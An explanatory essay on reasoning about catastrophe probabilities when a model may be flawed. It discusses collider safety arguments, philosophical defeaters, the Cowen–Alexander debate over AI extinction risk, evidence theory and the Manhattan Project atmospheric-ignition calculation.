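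*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander 2010) makes the same point informally. Alexander imagines that analysts at the website FiveThirtyEight build an election model that gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is the confidence level inside the argument. Someone outside the argument should be less confident, because election models can be wrong. If there were only a 1 percent chance that the model was badly wrong, and the race would then be even, the incumbent's chance of losing would be about one in 200, which is more than five million times the model's figure.

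### Where an argument can go wrong

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues give each of the three parts of a sound argument its own probability. Let T mean that the theory is adequate, M that its application to the case is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. Then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The probability that the theory was applied adequately is conditional because it depends on the theory. P(C) is not conditional, on the assumption that people are as likely to make an arithmetic slip with a good theory as with a bad one. Marta might be 99 percent sure of the theory of how water moves through soil, 85 percent sure that she applied it adequately, and 95 percent sure of her code. Multiplying these gives an 80 percent chance that all three are right. Tom could agree with her about the theory and the code but reach 20 percent if he thought that three boreholes on one bank gave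 her only a 21 percent chance of having applied the theory adequately.

Scientists have made serious errors of all three kinds. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat through the Earth that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory failed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory but left an important reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

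Some mistakes stay hidden until conditions become extreme. For nine years, the standard libraries of the programming language Java contained a search procedure that failed only on very large lists. Such mistakes are a particular worry for models of catastrophe, which people use to predict what happens under conditions nobody has tested.

Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at errors in other work. Cokol and colleagues found in 2007 that journals in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. They estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff gave the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 percent of the time. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and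 the *British Medical Journal* had errors, and audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found error rates of around 88 percent.

Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only if other scientists notice something important is wrong with it. They conclude from the hospital figures that a one in a thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation is not unreasonable. This assumes that risk analysts are better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check it, but are not many orders of magnitude more reliable.

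These rates don't give P(not A) for any particular model. A spreadsheet with a mistake in one cell may still give an accurate enough answer, and most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding and copying. The retraction figures come from biomedicine, and the hard sciences may be less prone to error. A safety report that many hostile experts have checked is probably more reliable than an average paper, while one whose authors badly want a certain answer may be less reliable. But the rates make it very hard to believe that any long technical argument has only a one in a billion chance of being flawed. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to get doses right, get them wrong more than a million times as often.

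### Whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, but a negatively charged one might attract and absorb atomic nuclei until it had consumed the Earth.

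Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this would not happen. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the assessment that Brookhaven relied on, argues that strangelets small enough for a collider to make are probably not stable enough to be dangerous, and that collisions of this kind are a poor way to make them. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) sought a limit on the risk that did not depend on these theoretical arguments.

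The safety argument for RHIC started from the fact that similar collisions have happened in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Moon and the stars all the time without destroying them. But the comparison is imperfect, because when a cosmic ray hits something at rest, whatever it produces keeps moving at close to the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up. In RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly and survive.

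Dar and colleagues therefore looked at the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. They calculated how many slow strangelets these collisions would have added over ten billion years to the gas from which stars form. A strangelet inside a star would eventually consume it in an explosion like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were increasing that number by half. The chance that a single collision would produce a dangerous strangelet therefore had to be below one in 10^19. RHIC would make about 20 billion collisions a year, so the risk was less than 2 in a billion per year.

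They concluded from this that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this was wrong, because at a risk of 2 in a billion per year, a collider that ran for that long would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. He also noted that over RHIC's planned ten years, the same annual risk would amount to 120 expected deaths, since 2 in 100 million multiplied by six billion people is 120. But 2 in a billion per year is only an upper limit, and Kent stressed that the calculation is consistent with a true risk of zero.

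According to Kent, the first version of Brookhaven's review described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew this after he criticised it, but the government had already authorised the experiments, partly on the basis of the original version. Kent's paper also contained a mistake, which doubled one of the reviewers' limits. He corrected the mistake in 2015, twelve years after writing the paper, when someone queried the figures, and noted that it made no material difference to his argument.

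Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the calculation by Dar and colleagues. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, which they say would easily overshadow the estimate of 2 in a billion. This comparison is incomplete because an error adds to the risk only if a catastrophe might follow. Their own formula multiplies the 0.3 percent by the fallback probability, and the result exceeds 2 in a billion only if the fallback probability is above about 7 in 10 million.

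The fallback probability could be lower than that. Kent observed in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that flaws in the astronomical argument do not affect the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets. Someone who found the theory very convincing could accept that the calculation might be wrong and still think the risk tiny. But they would then be relying on the theory that Dar and colleagues had tried to avoid using.

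In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, published five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised a more basic objection to some of the safety arguments. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because even if they were common, any observers would still be on planets that had survived so far.

This objection is weaker for strangelets and black holes, as Tegmark and Bostrom acknowledge. Astronomers can see other planets and very old stars that have survived, and in most scenarios their destruction would not have killed the astronomers. The exception is vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a state of lower energy. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere.

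To set an upper bound on that risk, they used the date of the Earth's formation, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They argued that if disasters were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded that disasters happen less than once in a billion years in any one place. They took the Brookhaven review to imply that natural collisions are at least a thousand times as likely as colliders to trigger a disaster, so they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

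Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this correction also contained an error. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first five billion years is the same whether it formed early or late, so we can't infer the rate from when the Earth formed. The argument would work only for disasters that could also ruin a region of space before any planet had formed there. Vacuum decay may be one of these, but asteroids and strangelets are not. Kent added that the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten under sufficiently cautious assumptions.

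When CERN was preparing the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, most of the concern was that it might make microscopic black holes, which some theories with extra dimensions of space allow. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered this concern with several arguments for the collider's safety, each of which would still hold if the earlier ones failed.

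The standard view, supported by several lines of theory, is that any such black hole would evaporate almost instantly. If this is wrong and the black holes are stable, most would start with an electric charge or a similar one. Cosmic rays would also have been making charged black holes, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped and trapped them, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun shows that charged black holes are harmless. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge, but the process that would remove it relies on the same kind of quantum physics as evaporation. Physicists know of no consistent theory in which one happens without the other.

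Finally, they suppose that the black holes are both stable and neutral, and calculate how fast they would grow. The growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity stops behaving as it would in extra dimensions. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would quickly have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser than the Earth, but astronomers observe such stars that are over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case.

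If three arguments each had a one in a hundred chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance that all three would fail would be one in a million. But the failures may not be independent. Suppose that when the argument about evaporation fails, the argument about charge has a one in two chance of failing too, and that when both fail, the argument about old stars has a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is then one in 2,000. The argument about old stars is the most useful backup because it relies mainly on well-tested physics at large scales and needs no theory of what happens inside a black hole.

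Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Mangano spoke of probabilities below one in 10^40 at a conference in Oxford. Such a figure can only be P(X|A). Ord and colleagues praised the arguments but thought the report should not be the last word. They calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the fallback probability would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume a probability that low without a substantive argument.

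That seems too demanding, because most flaws in a paper about black holes would leave the rest of physics intact, including the reasons to doubt that the LHC can make black holes at all. But Ord and colleagues were right that somebody should argue for the figure. A safety case also covers only the machine it was written for. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy of the LHC.

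### When the model predicts disaster

All these safety reports concluded that there was little or no risk, so almost any fallback probability was higher, and doubt raised the overall probability. Ord and colleagues note that doubt lowers the overall probability when the model's estimate is very high. Suppose a model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 90 percent and the fallback probability is 2 percent. If the model has a 50 percent chance of being sound, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 46 percent. If it has only a 10 percent chance of being sound, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 11 percent.

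The table shows the overall probability for other combinations.

| Chance that the model is sound | Fallback of 0.1% | Fallback of 2% | Fallback of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 81% | 84% |
| 50% | 45% | 46% | 60% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 10.8% | 36% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 30% |

To get below 1 percent overall, someone needs a very low fallback probability and near-certainty that the model is wrong. With *f* as the fallback probability, the condition is:

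P(A) < (0.01 − f) / (0.9 − f)

If the fallback probability *f* is 0.1 percent, the model can have at most about a 1 percent chance of being sound. If *f* is 0.5 percent, the limit is about 0.6 percent. If *f* is 1 percent or more, no amount of doubt about the model is enough, because *f* alone is too high.

Ordinary criticism rarely justifies that much doubt. Suppose Tom found ten problems with Marta's model, each with an independent 10 percent chance of making it unsound. The model would still have a 35 percent chance of being sound, and with a 2 percent fallback the dam would have about a 33 percent chance of failing. Tom would need 44 such problems to bring P(A) below 1 percent. He would do better to look for one decisive error, or for a rebutting reason such as solid rock under the dam.

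Small doubts therefore affect alarming and reassuring models very differently. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw can raise a one in a billion risk a thousandfold, but it lowers Marta's 90 percent only to 89.9 percent. Small doubts would matter as much for an alarming model only if its probability of disaster were as high as the collider reports' probability of safety. If a model put humanity's chance of survival at one in a billion, nearly all of the overall chance of survival would come from the small chance that the model was wrong.

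### Objections to the formula

The most obvious objection is that the fallback probability is a guess, so the result can't be more reliable than the guess. In the one in a billion example, a fallback probability of one in a thousand raises the overall risk a thousandfold, one in a million doubles it, and one in a billion barely changes it. Ord and colleagues admit that people are unlikely to find accurate values, but say that even crude ones can change how a calculation looks. This is true if people use the formula to find out what they would have to believe, as with the 0.15 percent for the LHC, but it doesn't justify quoting "one in a million" as though someone had measured it.

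Another objection is that a flaw may be harmless, as Kent's doubled figure was. The formula can handle this, but only if people define a flaw the same way throughout. If any mistake counts, P(not A) is high for almost every long argument, but the fallback probability should be low because most mistakes change nothing important. If only mistakes that undermine the conclusion count, P(not A) is lower and the fallback probability is higher. Someone who used the 88 percent from the spreadsheet audits as P(not A), but estimated the fallback probability as if every mistake were fatal, would greatly exaggerate the danger from a reassuring model and understate the danger from an alarming one.

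No model can estimate the chance of its own failure. An argument can allow for the failure of one of its parts, as Giddings and Mangano did when they supposed that black holes don't evaporate, but estimating P(A) for the whole argument takes a further argument, which could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues accept that this doubt never disappears completely, but independent arguments can shrink it until it is small compared with the stakes. They recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that the risk is real while another tries to assess it objectively.

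Their argument also applies to itself, since their paper could contain a mistake. They imagine someone who is 90 percent sure that it does, and that people should take reported probabilities at face value. This person would put the risk in the paper's example at 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, which is about one in 10 million. That is still a hundred times the report's figure, because the largest number in an average of very small numbers dominates unless its weight is tiny.

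This could make the method look too powerful. Anyone could say that dropping a pencil might destroy the world in some way that physics has overlooked, and no argument can reduce that chance to zero. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that very low probabilities are sometimes justified, and cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that otherwise nobody could run a lottery. A woman with one of ten million lottery tickets may suspect that the organisers have rigged the draw, but she has no reason to think they rigged it in her favour, so her chance of winning is still about one in ten million.

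## What to believe when the model cannot be trusted

If Tom stops trusting Marta's model altogether, he is left with his fallback probability. People easily mistake a successful attack on a frightening model for evidence that the danger itself is low.

### Undercutting and rebutting reasons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguished undercutting reasons, like Tom's, from rebutting ones, like solid rock under the dam. In his example of undercutting, an object looks red under a red lamp. Someone who learns about the lamp loses their reason to think the object is red but gains no reason to think it is another colour, because red things look red in red light too.

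Pollock and Joseph Cruz defined undercutting more exactly, as McGrath explains in *Undercutting Defeat* (2021). If P is someone's evidence for Q, an undercutting reason is a reason to doubt or deny that P would be true only if Q were true. Marta's evidence is that her program gives a 90 percent chance of failure. Tom's point about the boreholes is a reason to think the program could have given the same figure for a dam that would hold.

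If Tom went further and proved that the calculation was worthless, the probability of failure would drop to the fallback of 2 percent. That is slightly above the background probability of 1 percent, perhaps because Marta's measurements of leaky clay on the left bank would still be some evidence of danger. More criticism of the model could not lower the figure again, because the figure would no longer depend on the model, but the survey could. If engineers were 20 times as likely to find such rock under a dam that was going to hold as under one that was going to fail, finding it would change the odds of failure from 1 to 49 to 1 to 980, or about 0.1 percent.

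McGrath notes that one discovery can be both undercutting and rebutting. If Tom learned that Marta had drilled where the ground looked worst, he would have a reason to distrust her figures and also some reason to think the rest of the foundation was better. If she had drilled wherever the rig could reach, he would only have a reason to distrust her figures. A critic who wants to reassure people therefore has to show that the model overstates the risk.

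### Doubts about the person reasoning

Tom might also learn that Marta has hardly slept for two weeks and has made slips in other reports. This is higher-order evidence because it concerns the reliability of her reasoning rather than the clay or the boreholes.

McGrath treats it as a third way to lose the support for a belief. He was responding to an example from Scott Sturgeon, which in McGrath's version involves a milk taster who judges milk by smell but thinks she judges it by taste. Someone tells her, wrongly, that she is hallucinating smells. Sturgeon thinks she can still justifiably believe that the milk is fine, because she does not think her belief depends on smell. But if she distrusted her sense of taste, she would have a reason to doubt her belief, even though taste had nothing to do with it. People who worry about a catastrophe can make a similar mistake, such as crediting a careful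 argument for a fear that came from their friends.

*Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation* (Knoks 2021) analyses an example in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. In past disagreements, each has been right equally often. One gets $43 and is quite confident, then learns that the other got $45. It seems reasonable for the first friend to become much less confident in $43. Philosophers use the term "conciliatory" for views that recommend this.

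David Christensen holds that evidence of one's own unreliability should lower one's confidence even if the original reasoning was perfect. The diner who correctly got $43 should still set the calculation aside to some extent, because people who have made a mistake often feel just as confident. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that such evidence defeats good reasoning, because the bill and the rules of arithmetic still support $43, whatever the friend got. Ignoring the friend is a habit that leads to mistakes in many similar cases, but she thinks we can criticise the habit without denying that this belief is well supported. She also points out that people must use their own judgement to apply any rule about when to distrust themselves, and further evidence could cast doubt on that judgement too.

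Another difficulty for conciliatory views is that people disagree about whether they are true. Knoks describes someone who believes in free will and in a strong conciliatory view, and whose equally capable friend rejects both. The conciliatory view seems to require this person to give it up, and then it is unclear why the disagreement about free will should matter. Christensen accepts that a person in such a case may have to violate some ideal of good reasoning. Knoks builds a formal model in which the view's recommendations are consistent, and argues that it can be reasonable to give up the view and still become less sure about free will.

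Suppose Marta finds no flaw in her argument for catastrophe, but then learns that colleagues found serious mistakes in 10 of the last 30 calculations she had checked and passed. On Christensen's view, she should give her dam model roughly a two in three chance of being sound, which puts the overall probability of failure at about 61 percent. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, if her reasoning about the dam really is good, her evidence may support a higher figure despite her record. But Marta cannot tell whether her reasoning is good by looking at the argument, since she also found no flaw in the 10 bad calculations, so her record is a more useful guide to what she should believe now.

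Her record would count just as much against a calculation that the dam was safe. Someone who rejects an alarming argument because people reason badly about unprecedented events must also distrust confident forecasts of safety that rely on the same kind of reasoning.

### Cowen and Alexander on AI

In 2023, people publicly debated what to believe about AI if nobody can predict its effects. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observed that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow. He thinks nobody can foresee AI's medium-term or long-term effects either, including pessimists like Eliezer Yudkowsky and heads of AI companies like Sam Altman. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely.

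Cowen is distressed to read about people arguing themselves into serious worry about human extinction. He thinks the case for destruction is easier to put into words because destroying is easier than creating, and that people who reason about the future from a blank slate therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they talk. He thinks they also come to see the future as more predictable than it is. He calls extinction from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future anyone might imagine.

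The point about long discussion is a sensible undercutting reason, like the councillor's doubts about persuasive models of dam failure. But even if it meant that the pessimists' arguments provided no evidence at all, people would only be back at their background probability, which they would still have to estimate.

Cowen also argued that "we should take the plunge" with AI. He expected readers to ask whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, and answered that nobody could choose to stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway. He thought AI could bring immense benefits and help with other threats to humanity's survival, and that waiting might let China take the lead. He also supported work on making AI safe and had funded some of it.

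Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). He used the term for the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He had trouble finding a stronger version of Cowen's argument, and considered three possibilities but rejected them all.

One view is that things very rarely kill humanity, so people should keep a very low estimate of the risk until they have strong evidence against it. Alexander asks what this would imply if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but that would be a poor reason not to worry. There would also be no past cases from which to estimate how likely the starship was to kill everyone.

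Another argument is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is about 1 percent. The aliens might want to study humanity, buy uranium, win converts or settle on Venus. Alexander objects that this treats the outcomes as equally likely and equally specific. He could halve the estimate by thinking up another hundred harmless outcomes, without learning anything about the ship. A pessimist who listed 99 harmless outcomes and 99 different ways for the aliens to kill everyone would get 50 percent by the same method.

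When a claim is unproven, Alexander says, people should make a best guess, usually from how often similar claims are true, rather than treat it as having no chance of being true. He would doubt that an untested drug cures cancer, because most things don't. As he tells it, doctors at the start of the coronavirus pandemic found no studies of whether the virus could spread between people and told everyone to relax, though they had no evidence that it could not spread, either. His own estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction was 33 percent, and he complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean almost any probability.

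*AI 6 Agents of Change*, a round-up of AI news, reproduces Cowen's response, in which he called Alexander's account "a gross misrepresentation" and said it left out China, the lessons of history and the fact that AI was coming anyway. He thought people could not make AI safer until they had seen more of it. He also appealed to Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no single mind can hold all the knowledge scattered through a society, and to Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot assign probabilities at all. Alexander replied by comparing the situation to climate change, where China's refusal to stop burning coal would be a real problem but no reason to give up on limiting the damage.

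Cowen was right that the fallacy alone leaves out much of his essay. But his points about China and the end of stasis concern what people should do, and they would be equally strong whether the chance of extinction were 1 percent or 40 percent. Knightian uncertainty does concern belief, but it does not help him, because if nobody can assign probabilities to the future of AI, he cannot call extinction a distant possibility.

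Another problem with radical agnosticism is that extinction could be likely even if every specific scenario is unlikely, because many different scenarios could end in it. If there were 200 scenarios, each with a 0.5 percent chance, and 60 of them ended in extinction, the overall chance of extinction would be 30 percent.

### Choosing a reference class

Cowen's strongest argument is that the background probability of extinction is low and the evidence against that figure is weak, so the overall probability should stay low. This is close to the first version that Alexander rejected. The reasoning is valid, but whether it works for AI depends on where the low figure comes from.

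Alexander himself suggests one source, the record of major inventions. There have been about a hundred since agriculture, and none has killed humanity, so the rate is about 0 percent. But a hundred safe cases can't show that the risk is exactly zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple correction, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives 1/102, or about 1 percent. If the pessimists' arguments were only twice as likely to appear when the danger is real as when it isn't, they would raise this to about 2 percent. To reach 33 percent, the evidence would have to be about 50 times as likely when the danger is real.

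But Alexander can also find a reference class with the opposite record. About a dozen times, he says, an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor has wiped out its predecessor. That makes the rate about 100 percent, or 93 percent by Laplace's rule. To come down from 93 percent to 33 percent, someone would need evidence 26 times as likely if AI were harmless as if it were not. People on the forum LessWrong call this exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

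Neither class is a good match. Most inventions had no way of killing everyone, so the safety of the printing press is little evidence about machines that could outthink people. An early human species may have disappeared partly by evolving into its successor, which is different from being killed by it, and no species designed its successor. Narrowing the classes does not solve the problem. If only three past inventions could have ended humanity, and none did, Laplace's rule gives 20 percent, but that figure comes mostly from the two imaginary cases the rule adds. Tegmark and Bostrom's warning against treating survival as evidence of safety also applies to the record of inventions.

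Someone could use a weighted average of the two classes. With 90 percent of the weight on inventions and 10 percent on successor species, the fallback is about 10 percent, nearly all of it from successor species. To keep it below 2 percent, they would have to give successor species only about 1 percent of the weight. A low fallback therefore requires an argument that AI is much more like earlier tools than like a new species, and Cowen's point that nobody can predict the effects of technology is not such an argument. Alexander also needs an argument for his 33 percent, but he at least says that a number takes work to justify.

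### Whether total ignorance means 50 percent

Alexander claims that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question made of invented words. The claim has some merit, because a person who knows nothing about bloxors has no reason to favour either answer, and any other probability would favour one.

Giving a 50 percent chance to any claim we know nothing about fails when people apply it to several related claims. Suppose someone claims to know nothing about when AI might kill everyone, so they give extinction by 2050 a 50 percent chance and extinction by 2100 the same. This implies a zero chance of extinction between 2050 and 2100, which is far more confident than their ignorance justifies. They could also divide the future into three outcomes (people are extinct, worse off or better off) and get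 a one in three chance of extinction instead of one in two. Alexander objected that Cowen's argument might treat unequal scenarios as equal, and the same objection applies to treating "extinct" and "not extinct" as equal.

Using 50 percent for bloxors does little harm because nobody can see a better way to divide up the possibilities. But people do know things about AI and human history, and Alexander himself does not use 50 percent for AI. He is right that anyone who gives another figure has to argue for it, but choosing 50 percent for extinction would require an argument too.

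### Giving a range

If the evidence does not support a single number, a person can give a range, which philosophers call imprecise probability. Tom gives the model a 20 percent chance of being sound. Suppose he can say only that the fallback is between 0.1 and 30 percent. His overall probability of failure is between about 18 and 42 percent. The company can see from the width of the range how much depends on evidence that Tom doesn't have.

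Sometimes a range is all the company needs. If lowering the reservoir costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million in damage, it is worth doing whenever the chance of failure is above 2 percent, and Tom's whole range is above that. But if his range were 1 to 10 percent, lowering the water would be worth it at some values and not at others. The company could act on the highest value, but then it would have to spend money on any danger whose upper limit nobody could reduce. It could use the middle of the range, but that means choosing a single probability after all.

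The philosopher Adam Elga has raised another objection. Suppose someone's probability for X ranges from 10 to 80 percent. They can take a bet that loses $10 if X happens and wins $15 if it does not, and immediately afterwards a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Each bet looks bad at one end of the range, so a cautious person might refuse both, even though together they would have paid $5 whatever happened. Defenders of ranges can require people to plan for both bets at once, but they then need a rule for choices people don't foresee.

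A very wide range can also stop people from learning. If someone's range of probabilities for X includes both 0 and 100 percent, new evidence leaves both ends where they are, because no finite amount of evidence can move a probability of 0 or 100 percent. To learn, they have to rule out some values at the start, but total ignorance gives them no grounds for doing so.

### Belief and Plausibility

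*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends replacing probabilities with numbers from evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks that probability suits randomness better than ignorance, and that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes from ignorance.

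Lohn imagines a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Only one side definitely has a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a claim. Two sides definitely do not have a star, which leaves four that might, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If asked for a probability, the person might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star.

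Lohn records such a state of evidence as a triplet. It consists of the certainty that the event will happen (C), the certainty that it will not (N) and the remaining ignorance (I), which together add up to 1. He calculates probability from the triplet by ignoring I:

p = C / (C + N)

Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Two very different triplets can therefore give the same probability, as with two imaginary experts who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent.

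| Case | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Mostly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% |

Someone who hears only "25 percent" cannot tell whether it came from the well-informed expert, who has substantial evidence that there will be no catastrophe, or the mostly ignorant expert, who has almost no evidence either way.

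Triplets also show what an undercutting reason does. Marta's model taken at face value gives [0.9, 0.1, 0]. To allow for a source that may be unreliable, Lohn multiplies C and N by the source's reliability and adds the rest to I. If the model has a 20 percent chance of being sound, as Tom thinks, the triplet becomes [0.18, 0.02, 0.8]. Belief in a failure falls from 0.9 to 0.18, but Plausibility rises from 0.9 to 0.98, because Tom's doubt also discredits the small part of the model's output that counted against a failure. Depending on the fallback he chooses, Tom's overall probability could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.98. A rebutting reason, such as solid rock, would instead increase N.

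The safe uncertainty fallacy is the mistake of counting I as N. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Cowen could answer the last question by citing the safe record of past inventions, but not by citing the difficulty of prediction.

### Objections to evidence theory

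A serious weakness of Lohn's formula for probability, C / (C + N), is that discounting a source never changes the result, because it shrinks C and N in the same proportion. For Tom's triplet, the formula gives 0.18/0.20, or 90 percent, the same as Marta's model gave before Tom doubted it. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead gives Tom 58 percent, but it gives the mostly ignorant expert 49.9 percent, which brings back the problem with treating ignorance as 50 percent. Tom still has to decide on a fallback to get a sensible probability.

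The best-known objections concern how to combine evidence from several people. Dempster's rule multiplies their triplets, discards the part where they contradict each other, and scales up the rest. Lohn takes two experts who assign 15 and 20 percent to catastrophe and the rest to safety. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03, and on safety with 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, so Dempster's rule divides 0.03 by 0.71, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32. If the experts had assigned the rest to ignorance instead of safety, both rules would give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1.

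Dempster's rule can give strange results when people disagree strongly. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99 percent sure that the patient has concussion. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither has ruled out, so the rule gives it a Belief of 100 percent, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result is partly the doctors' fault, because each gave the other's diagnosis no chance. If each moved one percentage point from their favoured diagnosis to ignorance, the Belief in a tumour would fall to 1.5 percent. But a rule this sensitive to a single percentage point is risky to use on experts' guesses.

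Dempster's rule also requires independent evidence. If ten experts each gave [0.2, 0, 0.8], the rule would produce a Belief in catastrophe of about 0.89. That could be reasonable if each had found different evidence, but not if all ten had read the same essay. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. In one of his examples, it combines two experts' Beliefs of 0.045 and 0.06 into 0.052, while Dempster's rule gives 0.078. He admits that no method suits every case and that such large differences between their answers are a significant shortcoming.

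Belief and Plausibility do not settle what to do. A company that acted only on Belief would ignore most new dangers, because nobody has much evidence about them yet, but if it acted on Plausibility it would have to treat every danger nobody had ruled out as urgent. Lohn expects high Plausibility figures to encourage stronger policies on AI. However, a high Plausibility can come entirely from ignorance, so it cannot show that AI deserves funding more than other poorly understood dangers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, still thinks it provides a rich language for describing evidence.

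The triplets are most useful for deciding whether to investigate. If Marta based her 25 percent on a full engineering survey of the foundation, another borehole would probably change it little. If she based it on almost no evidence, one day of drilling might move it to 2 percent or 80 percent. Someone using ordinary probabilities can express the same difference by saying how far they expect new evidence to move their estimate, and the company can then compare that with the cost of drilling.

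## How past calculations of catastrophe turned out

Marta and Tom could also look at what happened after other people calculated the chance of a disaster. From the history of hydrogen bombs and reactors, they can learn which parts of a model tend to fail, and why some models gave the right answer even though their builders lacked important data. They can't learn from it whether their clay will hold.

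### Whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. The explosion would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, the fusion would release more heat, and the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, estimated that this was very unlikely. But according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule it out. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, and Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full argument a year later.

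Their model compared how fast fusion adds energy to the hot air with how fast the electrons in it lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. Since the three men did not know how often nitrogen nuclei would fuse, they deliberately chose values that exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched. The losses were still larger than the gains, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose. They called for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

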